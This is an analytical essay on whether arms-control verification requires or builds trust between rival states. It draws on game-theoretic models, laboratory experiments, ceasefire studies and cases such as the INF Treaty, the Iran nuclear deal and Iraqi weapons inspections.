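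A state that could survive being cheated can accept a lower chance of detecting it. If a strong reserve force raised the payoff for being cheated undetected from 0 to 0.5, a willing state with a one-in-five chance of catching its rival would hold back at a p of 25 per cent instead of 40. This may help explain China's caution about disclosure. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, reports that China has seen many proposals for reducing nuclear risks as threats to its ability to retaliate. If so, greater confidence in its forces might make China more willing to disclose more, even if its opinion of the United States did not improve.

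Verification requires confidence in the inspectors and in one's own ability to respond to a violation. It also requires a reason to think that the rival gains from the agreement, but not a belief that the rival would behave well when unobserved.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil come closest to following the order that the trust-first argument predicts. In the 1970s, military governments in both countries pursued nuclear technology outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each worried that the other might build a bomb. The two countries began to cooperate after settling a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979, and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the following year. In 1983, Argentina's president told his Brazilian counterpart that Argentina could enrich uranium before Argentina announced it publicly.

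The civilian presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil went further. In 1985 they declared that their nuclear programmes were peaceful and set up a joint working group. In July 1987 Alfonsín hosted Sarney at the enrichment plant that Argentina had secretly built at Pilcaniyeu, and in April 1988 Sarney hosted Alfonsín at a Brazilian enrichment plant at Iperó. These visits were confidence-building measures rather than verification, because the hosts chose what to show and the two countries had not agreed on any limits for the guests to check.

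Joint inspection came later, in 1991, when Argentina and Brazil agreed to use nuclear materials only for peaceful purposes and created an agency to account for them. Under this arrangement, each country's inspectors visited the other's plants. That December, the two countries signed an agreement that also gave the IAEA the right to inspect.

The sequence fits the trust-first argument, but it doesn't show that the visits were necessary. Both countries had returned to civilian rule, were building a common market and wanted easier access to foreign technology. Neither had much to gain from a nuclear arms race, so they were probably closer to willing rivals than to opportunists. Gray could reasonably have said that they reached an agreement because they no longer had much need for one.

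Even then, friendly presidents could not vouch for everything that happened in their countries. In 1990 President Fernando Collor publicly closed a deep shaft at Cachimbo that the Brazilian military had dug, apparently for a nuclear test. Joint inspectors gave Argentina some protection against a programme that a Brazilian president might not control.

Both countries had also long resisted full international inspection, which they considered discriminatory. The two former rivals accepted it alongside a system in which each country's inspectors checked the other, and found this easier to begin with than inspection by outsiders alone.

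### The Soviet change of mind on inspection

The INF Treaty is harder to reconcile with the argument that verification needs trust first. For decades Soviet leaders had treated most proposals for foreign inspection as a cover for spying. They feared that inspectors would help the United States find military targets. Egel and Vaynman add that Soviet leaders also expected that openness to Western audiences would make Soviet citizens doubt the system's authority.

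The Soviet position changed after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by the end of the century and said the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection as part of the process. That September, in Stockholm, it accepted inspections of military exercises. At a summit in Reykjavik in October, Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan came close to sweeping cuts in their nuclear arsenals but could not agree about missile defences. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying a deal on intermediate-range missiles to the wider dispute, and the two leaders signed the treaty in December.

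Relations were still tense for much of this time. Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan. In autumn 1986 the Soviet Union arrested an American journalist, and the United States expelled dozens of Soviet diplomats. American officials were also accusing the Soviet Union of breaking earlier arms agreements, and Egel and Vaynman point out that the Soviets addressed those violations only in 1989. The United States therefore negotiated and signed the treaty without trusting the Soviet Union to keep its promises.

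Egel and Vaynman attribute the new Soviet position on inspection partly to a change in how much secrecy Soviet leaders thought they needed. Those leaders could change their minds about secrecy without changing their view of American intentions as much. Gorbachev also had a strong interest in the deal because it would remove American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. American negotiators could see what he stood to gain, so they did not have to rely on his goodwill.

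Gray's defenders can reply that Gorbachev's rise was the kind of political change the paradox requires. He and Reagan had met twice before the Washington summit where they signed the treaty, and each had probably come to think better of the other. This is a fair objection to treating the treaty as proof that trust was irrelevant. But if any agreement between rivals counts as evidence that their hostility had already eased, no agreement could contradict the paradox. The Berlin Wall stood for almost two years after the signing, and the two armies still faced each other across Germany.

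The treaty's terms also limited the harm that undetected cheating could do. Both countries kept thousands of long-range nuclear warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have left either one defenceless. The United States could accept a deal with a government it distrusted partly because it could survive being deceived. Rivals would need better detection, or more trust, to limit a weapon that might give an undetected cheater a decisive lead.

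## Whether verification builds trust

The United States signed the INF Treaty without trusting the Soviet Union to comply, and American inspectors then spent thirteen years checking compliance. If such inspections build trust, two rivals could begin with a small, closely inspected limit and rely more on goodwill in their next agreement. If they do not, the rivals will need inspectors for as long as they want the limit to hold.

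Verification might create trust in several ways. A rival that passes repeated inspections may come to seem well-meaning. Agreeing to inspections may itself show that a state does not plan to cheat, since a cheater has more to lose from them. The scientists and officers who do the checking may also get to know their counterparts and go home with a better opinion of them.

### What clean inspections reveal about motives

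Suppose a state puts the chance that its rival is willing at 0.4. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, the state should compare how often a willing rival would pass inspection with how often an opportunist would. Assume that a willing rival always complies and inspectors raise no false alarms, so a willing rival always passes.

An opportunist's record depends on its chance of getting caught in time. In the game set out earlier, an opportunist that expects its rival to hold back cheats when that chance is below one third and complies when it is above. At 30 per cent it cheats, and still passes 70 per cent of the time. One clean year then raises the state's belief that its rival is willing to

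0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.49.

At 64 per cent the opportunist complies and passes every time, exactly as a willing rival would. The belief stays where it began:

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.4.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | What an opportunist does | Belief after one clean year | Belief after five clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cheats | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10% | Cheats | 0.43 | 0.53 |
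| 20% | Cheats | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 30% | Cheats | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 50% | Complies | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 90% | Complies | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In this game, a state can learn about its rival's motives only from inspections too weak to deter cheating, and it risks being cheated while it learns. If inspections have a 30 per cent chance of detecting cheating each year, an opportunist has about a one-in-six chance of cheating for five years without being caught.

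In practice, an opportunist may misjudge the odds or fail to control its own generals, so even tight inspection will expose a few. Suppose a willing rival passes inspection in 99 per cent of years and an opportunist in 97 per cent. Ten clean years then raise the belief that the rival is willing from 0.40 to only 0.45. Without inspectors, a willing state needs that belief to be at least 0.5 before it will hold back, so it should go back to racing if the two sides send the inspectors home after those ten years.

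When inspections find no violations, a state learns that its rival will probably comply next year if the inspections continue. It also has reason to think that the rival's leaders can deliver what they promise. This knowledge is valuable, but most of it is assurance, and a government that mistakes assurance for trust may give up the inspections that produced it.

A state's conduct is better evidence of its motives when it could have cheated without being caught. Russia stayed close to New START's limits in 2024 even without inspectors visiting, but satellites would probably have revealed a large build-up. American officials could not tell whether Russia had added a few warheads out of the satellites' sight, which would have been better evidence of how it behaves unobserved.

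### What agreeing to inspections reveals

A state may learn more from its rival's decision to let inspectors in than from what the inspectors find. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In the two-round version described earlier, a first step is most reassuring when opportunists will not take it.

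Accepting inspectors could be such a step. If 80 per cent of willing states and 30 per cent of opportunists would accept them, a rival that saw a 40 per cent chance that a state was willing should raise it to 64 per cent when the state accepts. Wheeler and colleagues likewise consider whether verification can be an act of trust as well as a substitute for it, because a state that opens its bases makes itself vulnerable.

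However, under the payoffs used so far, an opportunist has a good reason to accept. It gets 1 if there is no agreement and both sides race, and 3 under an agreement too well monitored to cheat on. It could get 4 by cheating on a loose agreement, but a wary rival will not offer one. An opportunist may therefore sign the same treaty as a willing state, and its signature will show mainly that it preferred the agreement to a race.

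A state reveals more about its intentions when it gives up something its rival had not required for a deal. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. He did not wait for NATO to match the cuts. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have needed those divisions, and one that only wanted to avoid the cost of an arms race could have bargained for something in return.

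Observers may also learn less from a costly gesture than they should. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played the game in changing pairs and produced 8,046 observations. They told each player whether his own payoffs were those of a benign or a hostile type, and the odds that his partner was benign. The first round was worth between a fifth and twice as much as the second.

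Costlier signals were more reliable, as the model predicts. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth least, but nearly 85 per cent when it was worth most. Yet even at the best stakes, pairs of benign players both cooperated in the second round only a little over 40 per cent of the time. When the chance of meeting a benign partner was two in three, that rate still reached at most 54 per cent.

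Pessimism explains part of the shortfall. Yoder and Haynes looked at benign players in situations where cooperating first was the better choice. Those who cooperated later guessed their partner's type correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who defected. The defectors also raised their trust by less after seeing a partner cooperate, 0.19 against 0.25. They earned less money too, an average of $0.65 in one such situation, compared with $0.91 for those who cooperated first.

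For *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They found that costly gestures of reassurance had the most effect on the people who needed reassuring least, so the gestures divided opinion. If officials react in the same way, a rival's offer to admit inspectors will do least to persuade the hawks whose votes a treaty may need. The experiments did not test whether people come to trust a rival after years of inspections.

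### Contracts and control in the laboratory

Some experiments suggest that enforcement can hinder trust. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan published the best-known one in 2002, and Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes its design. One player received $8 and could keep it or pass it to a second player. If the first player passed it, the money grew to $24, and the second player could split it evenly or keep $20 and return $4. The pairs played four rounds.

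In some pairs, the experimenters told the first player that the second had chosen a binding contract, then said after two rounds that the second player had now rejected it. First players passed the money on every time while they had the contract, but only about 40 per cent of the time once it was gone. First players who never had a contract passed the money on about 86 per cent of the time at the start, and showed no such fall in the third round.

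Malhotra and Murnighan conclude that people with a binding contract credit it for their partner's good behaviour and so learn little about the partner. This is the Bayes argument, which the players seem to have followed intuitively. But a first player might also reasonably take a partner's rejection of a contract he used to accept as a warning, and stop trusting him for that reason alone. The experiment cannot fully separate these two effects. Governments face the same ambiguity when a rival stops admitting inspectors.

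Malhotra and Murnighan suggest non-binding contracts as a remedy. An informal promise sets out what each side expects, and because a partner keeps it by choice, the other side has a reason to think well of him. Many confidence-building measures work in a similar way, since a state can break a voluntary rule of conduct with few consequences. However, an unenforceable promise offers little protection against an opportunistic partner.

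In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found that supervision made people less generous. They gave one player, the agent, 120 points, and each point he gave up was worth two to the other player, the principal. The principal could let the agent choose freely or require him to give a small minimum. About seventy pairs of students played each version.

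| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift when free | Average gift under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25 | 12 |
| 10 points | 23 | 18 |
| 20 points | 27 | 25 |

Requiring a minimum gift stopped the most selfish agents from giving nothing, but many of the others gave less because they took the requirement as a sign of distrust. Imposing a minimum of 5 points cut the average gift by about half. A minimum of 20 points caused almost no loss, because it forced selfish agents to give more. Most principals seem to have expected this reaction, and around seven in ten chose not to impose the minimum when it was 5 or 10 points.

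Later results make the effect look smaller. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the two weaker versions four times with 476 people. Control again discouraged some agents, but usually too few to make it counterproductive. But Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* cites half a dozen other studies in which devices for enforcing cooperation undermined people's own motivation to cooperate.

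Some research on business contracts finds that they diminish trust, while other work finds that they encourage partners to start cooperating. Lumineau (2017) argues that these findings are compatible because each describes part of a larger picture. In laboratory markets, trust and enforcement can also reinforce each other. Better enforcement greatly increases the gains from trade when trust is high, and more trust increases them only when traders can enforce their contracts.

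### How far the experiments apply to states

The experiments with contracts and control identify ways inspection could fail to create trust, but they cannot show how strong these effects are between governments. A government has far more at stake than a laboratory player, and it employs analysts to study why a rival is complying. It also outlasts its leaders, so what one president learns about a rival may be lost when he leaves office.

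Yoder and Haynes argue that officials are probably more experienced and more rational than students. If so, an effect found among students is more likely to have the same direction among officials than the same size, and officials may respond to reassurance better than the students did in the laboratory.

Falk and Kosfeld's result may apply less to mutual than to one-sided inspection. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the minimum than when the principal chose to impose it, so they seem to have minded the insult more than the restriction. Under New START each side inspected the other on equal terms, so neither could easily take an inspection as an insult. Iraq was forced to accept one-sided inspections after its defeat in 1991 and obstructed the inspectors for years, although it also had weapons programmes to hide.

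The agents also held back only what they would have given beyond the minimum. Control secured the minimum itself, which is mostly what arms control needs from states. A state that resents being inspected might stop volunteering information or offering extra visits while still keeping its weapons within the limit.

### Ceasefires with and without monitors

Ceasefires provide some evidence about real governments. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of why peace lasts after wars between states. Much of this work builds on Virginia Page Fortna's study of 48 ceasefires in wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Fortna argues that agreements can prolong peace by changing incentives, reducing uncertainty about intentions and controlling accidents.

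Fortna found that stronger agreements reduced the risk of another war. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes were all associated with longer peace. Peace almost always lasted where a zone kept the armies at least two kilometres apart. Fortna could not reach a conclusion about confidence-building measures because only about a quarter of the agreements included any.

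Other researchers have found some support for particular measures. Michaela Mattes studied 125 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995 and found that military inspections between the two claimants were effective. Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Dan Reiter expanded Fortna's data to 188 ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 and found statistically significant effects for on-site verification and aerial surveillance. But overall agreement strength, which they measured by combining the provisions, had no effect on how long peace lasted.

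Charap and colleagues class inspections, on-site verification and aerial surveillance as confidence-building measures. That label makes it easy to miss that all three let a state check what its rival is doing. The evidence therefore favours the measures most like verification, and shows very little about hotlines or advance notice. Joint commissions also did well, perhaps because they gave officers from both sides a regular place to argue about violations.

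These comparisons have a selection problem, since states do not accept monitors at random. Suppose that 80 per cent of 50 easy ceasefires last, that 40 per cent of 50 hard ones do, and that monitors make no difference. If 40 of the easy ceasefires and 10 of the hard ones have monitors, 72 per cent of the monitored ceasefires will last, against 48 per cent of the rest, and monitors will look very effective. If 10 of the easy ceasefires and 40 of the hard ones have monitors instead, the figures are reversed and monitors will look harmful.

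Fortna argues in *Peace Time* that states usually invest more in keeping the peace where it is hardest to keep. If so, simple comparisons understate the benefit of strong agreements. Fortna found, for example, that ongoing mediation went with a higher risk of another war, probably in part because mediators stay where peace is already in trouble. Fortna controls for signs of difficulty such as the history of conflict between the two sides, but nobody can directly measure how much each government wanted peace when it signed.

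Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen studied the same 48 ceasefires and focused on the settlement terms. They found that ceasefires reached under outside pressure were more likely to fail, and that good design could not stop a state from fighting again if it expected a new war to bring better terms. Their results are compatible with Fortna's if monitoring helps mainly where both sides find the terms acceptable.

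These studies measure how long peace lasts rather than trust, and peace could last because each side expects the monitors to expose an attack. *Ceasefire monitoring* (Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham, 2021) addresses trust more directly, drawing on four workshops with more than 200 practitioners, officials, researchers and parties to conflicts. Several participants thought that rivals who run the monitoring together, and handle incidents by agreed procedures, gradually gain confidence in each other. But the workshops also found that monitoring is least likely to build trust in the volatile conflicts that most need it.

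Buchanan and colleagues conclude that monitors are better at opening channels of communication than at policing violations, because punishment can make the parties defensive. The OSCE's monitoring mission in eastern Ukraine illustrates the limits of monitors who can neither settle disputes nor punish anyone. It published at least 2,887 reports before it suspended its work in March 2022. According to Charap and colleagues, it had no mandate to say who was responsible for a violation, and the ceasefire agreements provided no penalties.

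### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. The dispute arose partly because the rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so analysts who judged Soviet tests by American experience could overestimate their size.

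The two governments also disagreed about how to measure a test. Soviet officials favoured seismometers, which work from a distance. The Reagan administration wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. This method is intrusive because foreign scientists have to bring their equipment to the test site beforehand.

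They agreed to try both methods at both sites. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The results helped the two governments write new verification rules, which they signed in June 1990. The treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

Neither side learned much about the other's motives from the experiment, since the host chose the explosion and knew that its guests would measure it. But the experiment did improve the instruments, which can restore trust lost because of bad measurements. If American officials had lowered their estimate of Soviet good faith from 0.5 to 0.4 because of violations that never happened, correcting the measurements should have brought it back to 0.5.

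It also brought together weapons scientists who had spent their careers competing. The preparations took months, and each team worked for weeks at a site that its intelligence services had long watched from above. In early 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of the American weapons laboratories visited their Russian counterparts. The laboratories then worked together for two decades, largely on protecting Russia's nuclear materials from theft. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, has traced this cooperation to the contacts made in 1988.

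This is the best evidence that joint technical work can create trust between people, but it is weaker evidence about governments. The INF Treaty was already in force when the experiment began, and the Soviet collapse gave both countries an urgent reason to protect nuclear materials. The scientists who kept cooperating are also the most likely to remember the experiment fondly. Their friendships did not stop Russia from ending most of the joint security work in 2014, after its seizure of Crimea badly damaged relations with the United States.

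### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to accept tight limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. It could hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at a purity of no more than 3.67 per cent. A bomb normally needs about 90 per cent. The IAEA monitored the declared plants with cameras, seals and frequent visits. President Barack Obama said the deal rested on verification, not trust.

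The IAEA reported every few months that Iran was keeping to the limits. The main exceptions came in 2016, when Iran twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and then corrected the excess. In April 2018 Mike Pompeo, then the nominee for secretary of state and a critic of the deal, told senators that he had seen no evidence of a violation. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May.

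Trump objected that the main limits would expire, and that the deal covered neither Iran's missiles nor its support for armed groups abroad. Many critics feared that Iran would comply until the limits expired and then move quickly towards a bomb. Inspectors could not resolve this fear by reporting compliance, because Iran would have complied while the limits lasted whether it was willing to accept restraint or only waiting for them to end.

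A week before the withdrawal, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, displayed documents that Israeli agents had taken from an archive in Tehran. They described nuclear weapons work that Iran had done mostly before 2004 and had long denied. The documents did not show that Iran was breaking the deal, but evidence that it had lied in the past, when inspections were weaker, could change opinions about its motives more than another clean inspection report could.

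The inspections may have had little chance to persuade Trump, who had promised to abandon or renegotiate the deal before inspectors had built up much of a record. Britain, France and Germany read the same reports and stayed in the deal. They also distrusted Iran, but they thought the limits and inspections were worth having. Their disagreement with Washington was largely about whether a temporary, verified limit was enough.

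Iran had reason to distrust the United States, which had restored sanctions even though Iran had passed its inspections. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year while European governments tried to preserve some of its trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on the amount and purity of its enriched uranium, and the IAEA confirmed each breach within days. In 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 per cent and restricted the inspectors' access.

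## What inspection gives away

The Iran deal opened Iran's declared nuclear plants to inspectors but gave them no easy access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics saw this as a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman think the limit made sense because visits to those bases might have given the United States targets for a later attack.

Access that proves a state's compliance may also expose its secrets or weaknesses, a problem called the transparency–security trade-off. The payoffs used so far did not include this possible harm.

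### A watcher and an arming state

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an arming state and a watcher bargain over something they can divide, such as territory or influence. The arming state could try to build a weapon that would strengthen its position, and the watcher wants to prevent this. In each period the watcher either offers a division or takes costly action, which could be an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. After an offer, the arming state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. If it accepts, it decides whether to pay for an attempt at the weapon.

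Openness to inspection makes a rival more likely to notice an attempt to cheat. It may also help that rival in a war or an arms race, because its inspectors can find targets, recruit informants or discover weaknesses.

Without a deal, the arming state in the model tries to arm and stays closed to deny the watcher an advantage in any conflict that follows. It is not trying to hide its programme, because the watcher already expects one. If real governments think this way, a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence that a state is hiding something forbidden.

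Some deals can work without access. Let λ again be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and τ the chance that the watcher notices a failed one. The two sides together save S by having a deal, so S is also the most that the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than if the watcher caught and punished it, and k is the cost of an attempt. Ignoring the discount for delay, a deal without access can hold if

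[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 4, G is 15 and k is 0.2. The expected gain is 1.3. If the watcher's satellites and spies detect 20 per cent of failed attempts, the expected loss is only 1.12, so the arming state cheats. At 25 per cent, the gain and loss are equal, and a deal becomes possible. If G were 30, the watcher would have to detect two-thirds of failed attempts.

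Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is lower for a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons than for a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides know about a hundred others.

If satellites and spies cannot meet the requirement, the arming state can let inspectors in. This adds a security requirement that the inspectors not learn so much that the watcher would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. The watcher can offer better terms to make up for some of the arming state's losses, but it cannot credibly promise to ignore information that would help it win a war. The arming state could also expel the inspectors and then arm, so the deal has to be worth enough to outweigh both sides' temptations to break it.

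If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, no matter how tempting the weapon was or how slowly the watching state responded. Under perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain only what it could have gained by arming without a deal, and a deal would save both sides the cost of an arms race. In an extension by Coe and Vaynman in which both states can arm, no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

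How much inspectors learn depends on what else is nearby. They can check that a country is not producing bomb material by visiting a few large plants. To check that it is not turning existing material into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases, because the work is quick, needs little space and resembles ordinary explosives testing. A secretive state also has more to lose from a visit than one whose newspapers already report on its army. Inspectors in a data centre could similarly learn about its security systems, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out.

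### How much access is too much

The earlier payoff table gives a simpler version of the trade-off. An opportunist gets 3 from mutual restraint and 1 when both sides race, and it complies if d, the chance of being caught in time, is at least one third. Let c(d) be the harm it expects from giving inspectors the access they need to achieve d. It suffers this harm whether it complies or cheats, so the threshold stays at one third. But joining the agreement is now worth 3 − c(d), so it will refuse to join if c(d) is more than 2.

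Suppose c = 8d², so each further gain in detection raises c by more than the last. Any d from one third to one half then works. If instead c = 24d², then even at the lowest d that could deter cheating, c is more than the agreement is worth.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Deters an opportunist? | Harm if c = 8d² | Harm if c = 24d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| One third | Just | 0.9 | 2.7 |
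| 50% | Yes | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 64% | Yes | 3.3 | 9.8 |

When inspection gave nothing away, a 64 per cent chance of detection comfortably deterred an opportunist. Here, the inspection needed to reach that chance is too intrusive even on the milder assumption. A willing state gets the same payoffs as an opportunist from mutual restraint (3) and from a race (1), so it will refuse inspection at the same point. Two states that both want restraint could therefore race because proving their good faith would reveal too much.

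Better satellites can make such a deal workable. If satellites alone give a 20 per cent chance of detection, inspectors need to supply only the rest. Suppose the harm from inspection is then 24(d − 0.2)², where d is the total chance of detection. When d is one third, the harm falls from 2.7 to about 0.4. Any d up to about 49 per cent becomes acceptable.

### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to find and dismantle Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq obstructed them for years, and senior American officials concluded that it had weapons to hide. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found neither stockpiles nor active programmes. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

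Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspections to protect himself. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Iraqi office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and the palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work were also his homes. Inspectors could hardly check either without learning how to reach him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime, and almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind.

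This is strong evidence that a state may refuse inspection even when it has no forbidden weapons, but weaker evidence that safer inspections would have produced a deal. Saddam came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, so he had little to gain from cooperating. His plan to restart the programmes may also have given him a reason to keep inspectors away from his scientists. Coe and Vaynman reject another common explanation, that he wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, because the captured records do not support it.

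According to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, the inspectors rid Iraq of most of its prohibited capabilities even without its full cooperation. But destroying what they found could not convince the United States that nothing remained.

### Warships and aircraft between the wars

The great powers limited their largest warships in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. Neither treaty provided for inspections. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one before long.

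The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Inspectors could have checked such limits, but spies could not, because a factory could switch from civilian to military aircraft and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. Allied teams had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and even the French, who favoured strict controls, admitted that this had worked.

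Britain would not accept such inspections at home. Some of its stocks of war material were so low that the Admiralty thought the country's safety depended on keeping this secret, and the First Lord referred to the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

The American fear fits the model well. The British fear fits less well because it was partly about a friend, France. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against Germany, and inspections might have shown the French that the promise was worth little.

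The powers may have had other reasons for limiting ships and not aircraft. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the 1922 treaty, which also restricted fortified bases, as an attempt to make attack harder in the Pacific. Coe and Vaynman found little sign in conference transcripts and internal British and American papers that this motive determined which arms the powers limited. They cite historians who found that each government described the weapons it relied on as defensive.

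Governments may also have been seeking military advantage, as the Americans and British did when they held Japan to a lower ratio of warships. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply, through a deal. But this assumes that the rivals agree on who would win an arms race. If each expects to win, they may find no ratio that satisfies both.

### American and Soviet missiles

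American officials recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA observed that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but risk exposing more American secrets. The agency also tried to work out which side would learn more.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of long-range missiles and bombers, with inspectors to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. In 1972 the two countries signed the SALT I agreement, which limited missile silos and submarines and relied on satellites to count them. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites for making the agreement possible. But the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than the United States in 1964 and had largely caught up by 1972, so not wanting to be locked into permanent inferiority would also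 explain why it refused the first proposal and signed the later agreement.

The INF Treaty is better evidence, because the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit the same weapons twice within a few years, failing first and then succeeding. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". As agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States. They nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether. The final treaty limited them to agreed sites.

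Soviet leaders also decided that inspections were less dangerous than they had thought. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that the military was hiding incompetence more than protecting the country.

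This fits the model, but it also shows why the model is hard to test. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said about it. Gorbachev badly wanted a deal, and leaders who want a deal have a reason to decide that inspections are safe. The milder view of inspection could therefore have resulted partly from the decision to seek agreement.

Many scholars have blamed domestic politics for the failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman think that the trade-off lies behind these disputes too, because if inspection were harmless, governments could accept as much of it as their most suspicious politicians demanded. But even harmless inspection would not satisfy politicians who reject limits in principle. These probably include the American opponents of international constraints whom *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) accuses of deliberately eroding the expertise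 and political support that arms control needs.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off may not have caused all of that spending, since the rivals also disagreed about much else.

### Why missiles are easier than microbes

If the trade-off depends on what inspectors would see, some technologies should be much easier to limit than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two properties that matter. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how engineers develop it, where users deploy it and how fast they could convert it to military use. A state needs more access to detect cheating when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely armed forces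 and the civilian economy use the technology. If a technology is highly integrated, the same access exposes more unrelated secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: limits with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, drones and cyber weapons: hardly any limits |

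By the 1970s, the superpowers kept long-range missiles in hardened silos but launched satellites from well-known sites with large support buildings. The missiles had only one main job, so an inspector at a silo learned little about the rest of the economy or the army. Daley notes that in biotechnology, by contrast, the same fermenter could make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, in a building full of unrelated trade secrets. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing such secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

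Nuclear plants are hard to judge from outside because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But they are usually isolated from other industries and military forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear technology. They mentioned no danger to their other forces, and they saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

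Vaynman and Volpe, who examined 24 military technologies in 29 episodes, give a different explanation for the failure of the 1964 freeze. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so they were hard to tell apart in satellite pictures. By 1971 the two had become different enough for American analysts to distinguish, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections. If this is right, better satellites deserve less credit than Coe and Vaynman give them.

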